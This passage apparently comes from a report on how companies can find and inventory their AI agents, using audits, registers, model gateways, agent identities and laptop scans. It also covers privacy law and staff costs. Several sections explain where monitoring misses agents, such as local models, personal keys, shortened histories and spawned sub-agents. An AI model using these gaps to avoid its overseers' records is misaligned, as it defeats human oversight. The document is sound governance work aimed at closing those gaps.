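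Suppose the company has 200 teams and audits 20 of them, chosen at random. The auditors find 100 agents, 40 of which were already in the company's inventory of 400. The inventory therefore covered 40 per cent of the agents in the audited teams, so the estimated total is 400 / 0.40, or 1,000. This is capture–recapture again, with the audit as the second list. Random selection makes the audit a much better second list than a survey, because the choice of teams doesn't depend on who replies or which laptops have a scanner. Choosing teams whose managers volunteer would lose this advantage.

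The estimate is still rough, because some teams will have no agents and others dozens. The average of five agents per team also gives a total of 1,000, but if the standard deviation between teams is six agents, the 95 per cent interval for that total runs from about 470 to 1,530. The comparison with the inventory may give a more precise estimate if teams with many agents also have many listed in the inventory.

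Agents are likely to be concentrated in a few departments, as spreadsheets were at the insurer Wesleyan, so it makes sense to audit a larger share of the teams that probably have most of them. Suppose that 40 of the 200 teams are in engineering, and the company audits ten of those and ten of the other 160. The auditors find 150 agents in the engineering teams and 25 in the others. The company should scale up each group separately:

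(150 / 10) × 40 + (25 / 10) × 160 = 1,000

If it multiplied the combined average by 200 teams instead, it would get 1,750, because engineering makes up half of the sample but only a fifth of the company.

People may hide agents from an auditor for the same reasons they hide them in a survey. It should help if the company promises not to discipline anyone for an agent they disclose, and to let useful agents keep running during review. The company also needs a separate sample of server accounts and scheduled jobs that belong to no team, because an agent left behind by a former employee might otherwise have no chance of being selected.

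Finding no unlisted agents in a small sample of teams is weak evidence that the other teams have none. If auditors thoroughly examine 20 randomly chosen teams and find no unlisted agents, up to 14 per cent of all teams could still have some, at 95 per cent confidence. Lowering that limit to 5 per cent would require auditing about 60 teams and again finding none.

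## What registers and approval rules have achieved

A large company can't send an auditor to spend a day with every team and learn why each agent exists, but it can ask employees to register their agents or to get approval before they start one. US government agencies have kept similar lists of their AI uses, as required by law, and banks have kept lists of their statistical models. Only a quarter of the federal lists that auditors examined had complete information for every entry.

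### What only an owner can state

Suppose Maria manages customer service at an online shop and has an agent that pays refunds. Her declaration might read:

```
OWNER:           Maria Lopez, customer service
PURPOSE:         Settle refund requests of up to £50
ACCEPTABLE:      A customer sometimes gets a refund she wasn't due
NOT ACCEPTABLE:  Money goes to a card that didn't pay for the order
```

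A scanner could find this agent and report that it has permission to refund up to £500. But the scanner can't determine that the agent should stay below £50, so a £300 refund would look normal. Somebody has to choose that limit, decide which mistakes the shop can accept, and take responsibility for the agent when it goes wrong. The declaration also makes the technical evidence more useful, in this case by showing that the agent has ten times the permission it needs.

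This is a strong argument for asking people about their agents, but it doesn't show that they will declare all of them or answer accurately.

### The US federal inventories

US federal agencies must list their uses of AI at least once a year and publish the list. The Federal Reserve's *AI Use Case Inventory* (2026) cites the AI in Government Act of 2020 and a memorandum from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) as the basis for this requirement. Each entry is a "use case", meaning a problem or opportunity that AI may address. It can be a chatbot, a forecasting model or a plan for either, so the totals aren't counts of agents.

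The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the lists for the 2022 fiscal year in *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Of the 23 civilian agencies it reviewed, 20 reported a total of about 1,200 uses, only about 200 of which were in operation. Fifteen of the 20 gave incomplete or inaccurate data, for example by omitting a project's stage of development, and two had listed uses that they later decided weren't AI.

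Washington Technology's *Agencies have over 1,200 AI uses planned or in operation, watchdog finds* (2023) adds that some lists contained duplicates. The agencies blamed staff errors, different readings of the instructions, and entries made in anticipation of a project's next stage, according to Global Government Forum's *US agencies lack ‘comprehensive and accurate’ AI inventories, GAO report finds*. A company that used a form to list its AI agents could expect the same mistakes.

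The errors also proved hard to fix. GAO told 15 agencies to correct their inventories. In March 2024, the Department of Homeland Security offered its 2023 inventory as proof that it had complied, but GAO found that gaps remained.

These findings all concern the quality of the entries. GAO compared what agencies had reported with the instructions, and that comparison can't show how many uses the agencies left out. The share of uses that the federal inventories capture is therefore unknown.

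OMB published the latest inventory on 14 April 2026. It lists 3,611 uses from 56 agencies, up from 1,757 a year earlier, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). About half, 1,818, had been deployed or piloted, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026).

The doubling of the US federal list of AI uses may not mean that the use of AI has doubled. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* found that the number of agencies submitting uses rose from 21 in 2023 to 41 in 2025. NASA reported 425 uses, an increase of roughly 2,260 per cent, which implies that it had reported about 18 the year before. Its increase made up 22 per cent of the government-wide increase. Yet in GAO's review of the 2022 lists, NASA was one of the two agencies with the most uses.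 NASA is unlikely to have abandoned nearly all its AI and then adopted it again, so much of the change probably comes from what it chose to report. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings told the news site FedScoop that the government-wide growth probably came from better reporting, new use and NASA.

Even the number of uses in the earlier list is uncertain. *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) puts the growth at 70 per cent, which implies an earlier total of about 2,120.

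The inventory was also slow to appear. Internal guidance obtained by FedScoop set deadlines of 4 November 2025 for agencies to submit their lists and 2 December for them to publish. The first deadline fell during a government shutdown, which probably explains part of the delay. The Environmental Protection Agency released its list on 10 February, ten weeks late, and EPA's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2026) now has a version dated 4 May. OMB's combined list came 19 weeks after the December deadline. A company whose staff create two dozen agents each working day would add about 2,300 in that time.

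Neither GAO nor OMB seems to have published the staff hours that the inventories required.

### Banks' inventories of models

Banks keep lists of the models they use to estimate things such as a borrower's chance of default. The main US guidance on these models was SR 11-7, from 2011, until three banking regulators replaced it on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve calls the new guidance SR 26-2 (Federal Reserve, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, 2026).

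The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", according to *Model Risk Management* (2026) from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. It therefore covers a bank's credit-scoring model but not an agent that answers borrowers' emails. The guidance also sets no enforceable standards, and the regulators expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

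American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* concludes that banks will have to work out their own rules for agents. The regulators said in April that they would soon ask for information about banks' use of AI, including agents.

The guidance is still a useful example of how to divide the work. Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* lists a model inventory among the guidance's core elements. According to FindKnowDo's *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models*, a bank should test complex or important models more thoroughly, and should generally test a model before first using it. If the business need is urgent, the bank can start using the model sooner with other safeguards in place.

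There seem to be no public figures on how many models banks' inventories miss, how many errors they contain or how much staff time they take. The nearest evidence is Chambers and Hamill's description of a bank where several highly critical spreadsheets and databases were not on any list. The Federal Reserve attributes the new emphasis on risk to supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in modelling. This judgement comes from people who have seen many inventories, but they haven't published a measurement that others could check.

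### What research on unapproved IT found

*Causing factors, outcomes, and governance of Shadow IT and business-managed IT* (Klotz, Kopper and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 107 studies on unapproved technology in companies. Its introduction repeats a 2015 news article's claim that chief information officers "vastly underestimated" the extent of unapproved IT. The review didn't test the claim, although Canale and Soulis cite the claim as a conclusion of the review.

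The article, reprinted by TechCentral.ie as *CIOs vastly underestimate extent of shadow IT* (2015), was about figures from Cisco. In Cisco's *Shadow IT and the CIO Dilemma*, IT departments estimated that their companies used an average of 51 cloud services, while Cisco counted 730 in its customers' network traffic. Cisco doesn't state how much a service had to be used before it was counted, and the article ends by recommending Cisco's own assessment of cloud use.

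Cisco's *Shadow IT Rampant Pervasive and Explosive* later raised the figures to 91 estimated and 1,220 found. CIO Dive reported that an analyst at the research firm Forrester disagreed and put unapproved IT at 30 to 40 per cent. The article didn't make clear what this was a percentage of. Chief information officers may well underestimate unapproved IT, but the evidence that they "vastly" underestimate it comes from Cisco, which sold a remedy.

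The review is more informative about why people avoid the IT department. Klotz and colleagues cite studies in which the department responded slowly, didn't understand the work, or demanded extensive documentation even for small pilots. They also cite a study in which 80 per cent of the employees who broke IT standards didn't know they were doing so. A clear request might have been enough to get these employees to declare their tools.

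People also want to know what will happen to a tool once they declare it. Fürstenau, Rothe and Sandner (2020), in *Leaving the Shadow*, interviewed 29 people about 27 unapproved systems that had come to light in German and Swiss organisations:

| What happened to the system | Systems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ended without a replacement | 4 | Route computers in a recycling firm's trucks |
| Replaced by another system | 11 | An employee's database for planning IT projects |
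| Taken over by the IT department | 4 | A bank's system for distributing market data |
| Kept by the department that built it | 8 | A reinsurer's disaster simulation |

The systems that organisations discontinued or replaced generally had technical faults as well as problems with people, such as dependence on one programmer. Organisations discontinued only two of the eight most widely used systems. When the planning database had to be replaced, its creator helped to build the new one and shared what he knew. Other replacements felt like a "hostile takeover" and did not remove the distrust.

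Twelve of the 27 systems survived, but this share can't be taken as a survival rate for unapproved software, because Fürstenau and colleagues chose cases that the interviewees considered especially revealing and could include only systems that people were willing to discuss. For most systems, they had one person's account. The study shows that a company has options other than switching a tool off. Fürstenau and colleagues recommend that the company be open about how it will choose among these options, which could also give employees less reason to conceal an agent.

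### Whether forms and bans push agents out of sight

Max Goss, an analyst at Gartner, argues that blocking agents makes matters worse. According to IDM's report of his talk, he says employees who can't work with the approved tools will "likely go around the organization's controls". A long form or a slow approval could have the same effect. An engineer who has to wait six weeks for permission might run the agent on her own laptop, where the company's scanners can't find it.

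The argument is plausible, but Goss's talk, as IDM reports it, offers no data for it. Other sources provide some indirect evidence:

| Evidence | Why it doesn't settle the question |
|---|---|
| Slow IT departments and heavy paperwork are among the motives in the studies that Klotz and colleagues reviewed | Most of the studies are qualitative and don't measure how much use a form displaces |
| Cisco found unapproved cloud services even in organisations that block internet traffic | Cisco doesn't compare the amount with that in other organisations |
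| A mathematical model cited by Canale and Soulis finds that bans leave risk close to where it started | The result depends on the model's assumptions about how people behave |
| In a survey cited by Canale and Soulis, 61 per cent of employees had avoided revealing their use of AI | They may have hidden it for other reasons, such as embarrassment |

However, Fürstenau and colleagues cite earlier work in which strict IT policies discouraged people from using unapproved systems. A ban could therefore leave fewer agents but make the remaining ones harder to find. Samsung banned generative AI tools in 2023 after employees uploaded source code to a public chatbot, but Canale and Soulis report no measurement of what its staff did afterwards.

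A company could test the objection by introducing the form in 50 randomly chosen departments, leaving another 50 without it for six months, and searching all 100 for undeclared agents before and after. If undeclared agents increased more in the departments with the form, that would support Goss. The search should include network and billing records as well as laptops, although it would still miss agents on personal computers.

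### When approval should come first

Some agents can do serious harm before anybody reads a declaration. If Maria's agent could refund any amount to any card, it could lose a great deal of money on its first morning. Klotz and colleagues think a ban on unapproved IT may be reasonable for critical processes and highly regulated businesses, but reject a complete ban elsewhere. The bank regulators prefer testing before first use for the same reason.

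Approval is also easier to enforce for these agents, because they need access that the company controls. The manager of the payments system can refuse to issue a password for an agent until a reviewer has approved it. If an employee skips the review, the agent can't make payments. This doesn't stop a computer-use agent that works through an employee's own login, so the company would also need to limit what that login can pay without a second person's consent.

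Deciding which agents need approval is difficult. Federal agencies have to mark "high-impact" uses of AI, which must meet minimum standards for managing risk, and FedScoop found large differences in how many such uses agencies disclosed. Some agencies may have more of them, but the label is also broad enough for agencies to interpret it differently. A company would probably get more consistent answers to a factual question, such as "Can this agent pay money, delete records or write to customers without a person approving each action?"

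### The staff hours for 10,000 agents

A company with 10,000 agents could choose among three designs. It could require approval for every agent, ask for a short declaration for every agent, or ask for the declaration and fully review only the agents above a threshold of access or harm. No study seems to have compared the three, but a rough calculation shows how much they differ in cost. It assumes that:

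- the 10,000 agents have different designs, and each has one owner
- a declaration takes the owner ten minutes, about as long as Wesleyan's pilots needed to assess a spreadsheet or similar tool
- a full review takes the owner two hours and reviewers three hours
- 5 per cent of the agents, or 500, are above the threshold
- in both designs with declarations, reviewers also spend half an hour on each of 500 randomly chosen declarations

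Apart from the ten minutes, these figures are guesses that a company should replace with its own.

| | Approval for every agent | Short declaration only | Declaration, with review above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners' hours | 20,000 | 1,667 | 2,667 |
| Reviewers' hours | 30,000 | 250 | 1,750 |
| Total hours | 50,000 | 1,917 | 4,417 |
| Owner and purpose recorded | Every agent | Every agent | Every agent |
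| Access checked by a reviewer | Every agent | A sample | Every agent above the threshold, and a sample |

Approving every agent would take 31 full-time employees a year, assuming each works 1,600 hours. If only agents above the threshold were reviewed, ten people would finish in about six weeks.

Even if 20 per cent of the agents were above the threshold for review, the total would rise only to 11,917 hours, less than a quarter of the time needed to approve every agent.

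If every agent needs approval, a reviewer might find a fault in one that looked harmless, but the extra checking takes about 45,600 hours for 9,500 low-risk agents. At £50 an hour, that costs £240 per agent. Reviewing them is worthwhile only if it prevents more than £240 of harm per agent on average, which seems unlikely for an agent that compiles a weekly digest.

The main weakness of a threshold is that owners can misclassify their agents. Suppose the owners of 50 of the 500 high-risk agents answer the question incorrectly. Those 50 are then among 9,550 agents that get no full review, and a random check of 500 declarations would find only two or three of them. Comparing the answers with technical records of access, such as the connector lists on low-code platforms, would probably find more. The company could also use those records to fill in part of the form, so that owners answer only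 the questions that need a person.

A declaration goes out of date when the agent changes. Asking every owner to repeat it each year would take another 1,667 hours, and many would probably copy last year's answers. It makes more sense to ask again when the agent gets a new owner, a new purpose or access to another system.

None of the three designs covers agents that nobody declares. If the owners of 4,000 of the 10,000 agents don't declare them, requiring approval for all of the other 6,000 would take 30,000 hours, compared with about 2,750 for review above the threshold. The extra 27,250 hours wouldn't reveal any of the missing 4,000. A one-day audit of 60 randomly chosen teams would take about 480 hours of engineers' time and could find some of them.

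## Recording agents automatically when they are created and run

An agent that nobody has declared may still need access from the company before it can work. A script that calls a paid model needs a key, and an agent that reads the invoice system needs a login. If the company records an owner and a purpose each time it grants access, it can fill much of the inventory automatically. It still has to look for the agents that need nothing from it.

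### Records from steps that builders already take

Suppose Omar, an analyst in purchasing, writes an agent that compares suppliers' invoices with the company's orders and emails suppliers about errors. He needs a model key, a secret string that his program sends with each request so the model's provider knows whom to bill. The company's page for requesting keys takes his name and department from his login and asks only for the program's name and a sentence about its purpose.

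Other steps can leave similar records. The costs here are rough estimates, and the exact fields depend on the product:

| Step | Fields recorded | Agents that bypass it | Cost to the builder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requesting a model key | Requester, department, purpose, spending limit, expiry date | Agents that use a personal account, a borrowed key or a local model | About a minute |
| Calling a model gateway | Key, model, time, volume, names of tools | Agents that contact a supplier directly or run on its servers | Changing one address in the settings |
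| Receiving an agent identity | Identifier, name, accountable person, permissions | Agents that act through an employee's login | One command or a short wizard |
| Publishing on a low-code platform | Maker, connectors, sharing | Agents built anywhere else | None |
| Deploying from a standard template | Repository, team, tools, version | Agents written from scratch | Little for a new agent, perhaps days for an old one |

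If Omar's agent ran on his laptop with a local model and his own login, it would bypass all five.

The company should issue a key for each program, not for each person. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) points out that keys usually identify only a user or a device. If Omar uses one key for both his agent and a script that labels emails, the records will show one program doing both jobs. A key also doesn't show that a program is an agent, because a fixed workflow needs one too.

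Slow approval could push builders to use personal accounts, so the company should issue keys immediately. It can do this safely if each key has a low spending limit. The company can then ask more questions when somebody wants to raise the limit.

A standard template is a ready-made project that contains the agent loop, error handling and logging. When Omar deploys his agent from it, the deployment system can copy his team's name and the list of tools into the inventory. The template may also save him time, since he doesn't have to write the loop, error handling and logging himself.

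### What a model gateway can infer

A company can keep its suppliers' keys inside the gateway and give builders keys that work only there. Every request then passes through one place, together with the model's reply. In the basic agent loop, a request contains the tool definitions, the model's earlier tool requests and the results. The gateway can use these to look for signs of an agent:

| Evidence in the traffic | What it suggests | Why it can mislead |
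|---|---|---|
| Tool definitions | The model can request actions | The developer may use them only to get an answer in a fixed format |
| A returned tool result | A program ran the tool and sent back the result | A fixed workflow may always do one lookup before the final answer |
| Another tool request after a result | The model chose an action after receiving a result | The tools may be simulated, as in a test |

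Omar's agent requests the order for an invoice, receives it, and then requests an email to the supplier. That sequence is good evidence of an agent, and the gateway can often find it in a single request because each request repeats the whole conversation. The gateway should still check several weeks of traffic for each key, since an agent may need only one tool for an easy task.

For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic had Claude classify a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its customers' programs. Software engineering accounted for nearly half. About 80 per cent of the calls came from agents that appeared to have some safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 0.8 per cent of the actions appeared to be irreversible. A company could classify its own tools in the same way to find the agents that can make payments or write to customers.

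The same study shows where this method fails. Anthropic had no reliable way to group its customers' separate requests into sessions, so it analysed each tool call on its own. It could link requests from Claude Code because it makes that product. It also couldn't tell whether a financial trade took place, or whether a person reviewed an action after the model requested it. Because the sample consisted of calls, agents that take many steps were overrepresented. A company that ranked its agents by number of requests would have the same problem.

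Unlike the supplier, a company that runs a gateway knows who holds each key and can require a label for each session. But the gateway's records still have gaps. A home-made agent can describe its tools in ordinary text and pick commands out of the model's reply, which leaves the structured fields empty. If the supplier runs the tools, several searches may happen between a request and its answer. An agent that shortens its history, or starts a second agent with a fresh conversation, breaks the sequence.

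In August 2026, OpenAI set a goal of monitoring all its tool-connected workloads. To do that, it needs to know which workloads are connected to tools. A gateway can supply much of that list, but it will miss any workloads that don't use it.

### Identifiers, logs and delegation

A key identifies whoever pays for the model, but the systems an agent acts on need to identify the agent itself. Chan and colleagues propose giving each instance of an AI system an ID with a unique identifier and a set of attributes. They define an instance roughly as one user's chat session, so an ID would identify a single run of Omar's agent. The attributes could include past incidents, test results and any other instances it started. If Omar's agent started ten more agents to contact ten suppliers, an investigator could trace all ten back to his.

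An ID is useful only if nobody can fake it. An attacker could alter an ID in transit, invent one, or attach a genuine ID to a different agent. Digital signatures help against invented IDs, but *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warns that IDs can also be stolen.

In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) combine identifiers with two kinds of monitoring. Real-time monitoring checks actions as they happen and can pause a large payment until the user confirms it. Activity logs record an agent's inputs and outputs to help reconstruct incidents. An "agent card" attached to the identifier would list the agent's goal, tools, permissions and the people behind it, which is close to an inventory entry. Chan and colleagues suggest collecting more detail where the risk is higher, but warn that people can bypass all of these measures by running downloadable models on their own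 hardware.

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, describe how an agent could prove whose authority it has. They extend OpenID Connect and OAuth 2.0, the standards behind many "sign in with" buttons and app permissions. For Omar's agent, it would work as follows:

1. Omar logs in and receives a signed token that identifies him.
2. The company's identity service registers the agent and issues a token that identifies it. This can happen in the background when he creates the agent.
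3. Omar signs a delegation token that refers to the other two. It states that the agent may read invoices and email suppliers until 31 December.
4. The agent presents the tokens to the invoice system, which checks them before it allows access.

The invoice system can then record both Omar and his agent, and he can withdraw the delegation without changing his own password.

These are designs, and none of the four papers measures how many agents in a real company would get an identifier. Canale and Soulis raise the central objection that such proposals assume cooperative agents, whereas someone running an unapproved script has no reason to give it an ID.

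### Microsoft's agent identities

Microsoft sells a version of this called Entra Agent ID. Microsoft says each agent identity has an identifier, a display name and a template, called a blueprint. It can also have a sponsor, the person or group accountable for the agent. In one of Microsoft's examples, the sales teams for North America and South America each have a sales assistant with its own identity. Both assistants share a blueprint, so the administrator can disable all the sales assistants together.

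This separates an agent's definition from its instances, which the Defender inventory in the first section doesn't do. When an agent acts for a signed-in employee, Entra can also issue a token that names the employee as the user and the agent as the actor.

Builders need to do little to record an agent. Microsoft has a command-line tool that creates the blueprint and identity and sets up the permissions with one command. Its setup process also asks for an owner and a sponsor when somebody creates a blueprint. Microsoft can create the identity automatically for Copilot Studio agents, but this feature is still in preview.

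An agent's record can still lack a sponsor, the person accountable for the agent. Microsoft states that every agent identity needs at least one sponsor, but Rencore, whose software manages these identities, offers an alert for those without one, so a company should check. When a sponsor leaves, a Microsoft workflow can transfer the role automatically, although the new sponsor may know nothing about the agent. Microsoft staff said in May that companies could require sponsors to review their agents periodically but had to handle the reviews manually (Microsoft, 2026).

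Agents' activity is harder to extract than a list of their identities. Microsoft says its audit logs don't separate agents from other accounts by default. An agent identity appears as an application, and an agent with its own user account appears as a user. To pick out the agents, somebody has to match the identifiers in the log with those in the directory. If the company deletes an agent, its user account stays in the directory, though nobody can sign in with it.

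A program with an agent identity may not contain an agent loop, since a developer could presumably request an agent identity for a fixed workflow. To find such cases, the company can compare the directory with its gateway records and check any identity whose program never receives a tool result.

### Telling users instead of blocking them

A laptop scan may still find an agent that bypasses every automatic record. When Agent Detector, the scanner that Canale and Soulis built, finds agents, it opens a window on the user's screen that lists them, marks which are unapproved, and gives the company's AI policy and a contact address. The scanner never blocks anything, but the user has to tick a box before closing the window, and the computer logs the acknowledgement.

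Canale and Soulis argue that most people who use unapproved agents mean well and may not know that a policy exists. Like Goss at Gartner, they think that blocking drives agents out of sight. Other products already block programs if a company wants that. Microsoft's local-agent discovery doesn't notify users, while Rencore can email the user or owner about an unapproved tool.

The notice has several limits:

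- It appears only if the scan finds the agent, so the owner of a script that runs for ten minutes will probably never get one.
- It returns after every scan for as long as the agent remains. With hourly scans, an employee could see eight in a working day.
- The logged acknowledgement isn't proof that anybody read the text, because any program running under the user's account can write the same entry.
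- A false alarm interrupts somebody who has done nothing wrong.

Canale and Soulis tested how well the scanner detects agents, but not how people respond to the notice. Nobody knows whether the notice leads people to declare an agent, remove it or just click the button. I would show the notice once for each new agent and again when the policy changes. I would also have it ask what the agent does and record the answer directly in the inventory.

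### Privacy and labour law

A company that scans laptops or logs model requests is monitoring its employees, even if it only wants to list agents. Canale and Soulis discuss the rules in the European Union and France, which they consider among the strictest.

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an employer needs a legal basis for the monitoring. This will usually be its legitimate interest in keeping its systems secure, although public authorities can't rely on that basis for their official tasks. Consent is a poor basis because employees are rarely free to refuse, so ticking the box in the notice doesn't count as consent. The employer must tell staff what it collects and collect no more than it needs. If the risk to employees is likely to be high, it must also assess the effects on privacy first. Canale and Soulis think a company should expect to need this assessment for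 an hourly scan of every laptop.

French law bars employers from collecting personal information through a device that employees don't know about. A company with at least 50 employees must consult its works council before it introduces a way to monitor their activity. The monitoring must also be proportionate, and the French data protection authority generally considers permanent surveillance excessive.

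These rules affect how a company can test a scanner. Canale and Soulis recommend first running it silently, without sending notices, to find out how many false alarms it raises. In France, the company would have to inform its staff and consult the works council even before this silent phase.

Even an hourly scan that reports an active agent builds up a timeline of when somebody works. Agent Detector doesn't read prompts or file contents, but a gateway handles the full text of every request, including tool results. For an inventory, the company needs only the key, the names of the tools and perhaps the date of last use, so it can discard the rest unless it needs fuller logs for a high-risk agent. Chan and colleagues suggest limiting access to logs too, for example by giving most people only totals and requiring a reason to see an individual's records.

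### Growth and automatic expiry

A list that fills itself will also keep growing unless something removes old entries. In the growth model by Canale and Soulis from the first section, the stock X of unapproved scripts, automations and tools changes each month as follows:

X(t+1) = (1 − δ + σφ) · X(t) + ρ · A(t)

Each of the A employees who use an unapproved agent adds ρ items to the stock. A share δ of the stock is retired or abandoned, and the stock reproduces at rate σφ.

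If A stays constant and δ is larger than σφ, the stock levels off when X(t+1) equals X(t):

X = ρ · A / (δ − σφ)

With ρ at 0.5, σφ at 0.10 and δ at 0.15, the formula gives 0.5 / 0.05, which is the earlier figure of ten items per user. If δ is 0.05 instead, the stock grows without limit, eventually doubling roughly every 14 months.

The result depends heavily on the reproduction rate, which nobody seems to have measured. If σφ were 0.02 instead of 0.10, the stock would level off at about 17 items per user even with δ at 0.05. Canale and Soulis add that the model leaves out limits such as people's attention and computing budgets. A company could begin to measure σ by recording in each new agent's identity which agent created it, though this would miss unregistered agents.

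A rule that switches off any agent nobody has used for three months would mostly remove items that have already left X, because δ already includes items that people abandon. If δ is 0.05, the stock in use keeps growing with or without this rule. To slow that growth, the company has to retire items that people still use or reduce the number they create, for example by offering approved alternatives.

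Expiry is still worthwhile because an abandoned agent can keep its access. Suppose the number of items in use holds steady at ten per user, and users abandon every item they stop using instead of deleting it. Each user then abandons 1.5 items a month, or 18 a year. If nothing removes them, there will be 36 abandoned items per user after two years, perhaps with working passwords. If access expires three months after an item's last use, only about 4.5 abandoned items per user will still have it at any time.

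The rule needs to define "unused". An agent that summarises every incoming email can stay busy for years after people stop reading the summaries, so the company could also ask the owner to confirm once a year that the agent is still needed. An agent used only for the year-end accounts needs a longer inactivity limit, perhaps 13 months.

Letting an agent's key or permission expire is safer than deleting the agent, because the owner can restore access in a minute. The delegation tokens that South and colleagues propose can carry an expiry date, and Microsoft staff say that Microsoft's access policies can set one for an agent's access to company systems. Expiring a company key also stops a home-made agent that depends on it, but not an ordinary script that the agent left behind, because the script doesn't call a model.

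### Restricting every program instead

A company could limit what every program can do, without identifying which ones are agents. For example, its payments system could block any transfer above £500 without a second person's approval, whether the request comes from an agent or a backup script. South and colleagues note that limits on resources work the same way for a script, an agent or a more traditional workflow. The limits also hold if somebody tricks the model into requesting a harmful action.

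This argument is strong because such limits protect the company from agents it never found. They also cover fixed workflows in which a model's output triggers a payment, so nobody has to argue about whether those workflows count as agents.

Restrictions are hard to write for every case, though. South and colleagues say that formal permission rules describe resources well but open-ended tasks badly, that they can become very long, and that people have to adapt them to each system. A rule can restrict Omar's agent to suppliers' email addresses, but it can't easily check that each email concerns a real error on an invoice. Asking Omar to approve every email would help at first, but people who get too many requests start to approve them without reading.

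A greater difficulty is that many agents use a person's login. Omar may need to read every contract in his department, while his invoice agent needs only the orders. If both use his account, a limit strict enough for the agent would stop him from doing his job. The company can give the agent less access only if it can tell which of them is acting. If every program had its own identity, the company wouldn't have to decide which ones are agents, but *Infrastructure for AI Agents* warns that this could be infeasible because traditional software doesn't have IDs.

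With restrictions alone, responders also wouldn't know whom to call when an agent misuses its legitimate access. I would start with strict limits on the few actions that could do serious damage, and apply them to every program. The company can then use the inventory to narrow individual agents' access.

### A procedure for a company of 50,000 people

Suppose a company of 50,000 people keeps all the automatic records described above, scans its laptops and repositories, and has consulted its staff about the monitoring. All the numbers in this example are invented.

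The first job is to merge the records and remove duplicates. Here, an entry counts as new if it is an agent design that isn't already on the list from the rows above it:

| Source | Entries | Removed or linked to another entry | New designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-code platforms | 9,000 | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| Agent identities | 4,000 | 3,200 | 800 |
| Model keys and gateway | 2,500 | 1,300 | 1,200 |
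| Laptop scans | 14,000 | 13,300 | 700 |
| Templates, repositories and build logs | 1,500 | 1,200 | 300 |
| Total | 31,000 | 22,000 | 9,000 |

Each source needs its own method:

- **Low-code platforms.** Set aside 3,000 fixed chatbots and assistants that can't take actions.
- **Agent identities.** Use the platform's own identifier to link 3,200 identities to low-code agents already on the list.
- **Model keys and gateway.** Set aside 700 keys whose programs look like fixed workflows, and link 600 to agents that already have an identity.
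- **Laptop scans.** Group 13,350 installations under 50 well-known products. The other 650 entries are home-made scripts. Keep the link to each installation.
- **Templates, repositories and build logs.** Set aside 1,200 entries that duplicate others or show only that a coding agent edited the code.

Agent Detector records that a key is present but never its value, so the company has to match each laptop script to a gateway key by user, laptop and date. I allow 200 hours for analysts to check doubtful matches.

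Next, the company asks owners only for what the records can't show. The 50 well-known products each need one answer from the IT department, not one from every user. Another 4,000 low-code agents have a single user and can only read that person's own files. Nobody has to answer questions about these unless their access or sharing changes, and their access expires if they go unused. That leaves 5,000 designs. The form already contains the owner, tools and date of last use, so the owner only has to correct mistakes and answer two questions:

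1. What is this agent for?
2. Which mistake by it would be unacceptable?

At three minutes each, this takes 250 hours. If an agent's owner doesn't reply after two reminders, the agent loses its access first and stays on the list in case somebody asks for it back.

The company then reviews the riskiest agents, which are those that can make payments, delete records or write to customers without a person's approval. It checks the selection against technical records of access as well as the owners' answers. If it selects 450 agents and each review takes the five hours assumed in the previous section, the reviews will take 2,250 hours.

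Finally, engineers spend a day with each of 60 randomly chosen teams to find out what is missing from the records, which takes 480 hours. The whole procedure takes 3,180 hours, or about a year's work for two full-time employees.

Suppose the engineers find 300 agent designs in those teams, and 240 were already on the list. This suggests that the list covers about 80 per cent of all designs, so the total is about 11,250, with 2,250 missing. The engineers should record how each of the 60 unlisted designs went unrecorded. If most use personal model accounts because a company key takes two weeks to arrive, issuing keys faster will probably help more than buying another scanner.

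After the first year, the company can merge the records every night and contact somebody only when an agent's access, audience or purpose changes, or when its owner or sponsor is about to leave.
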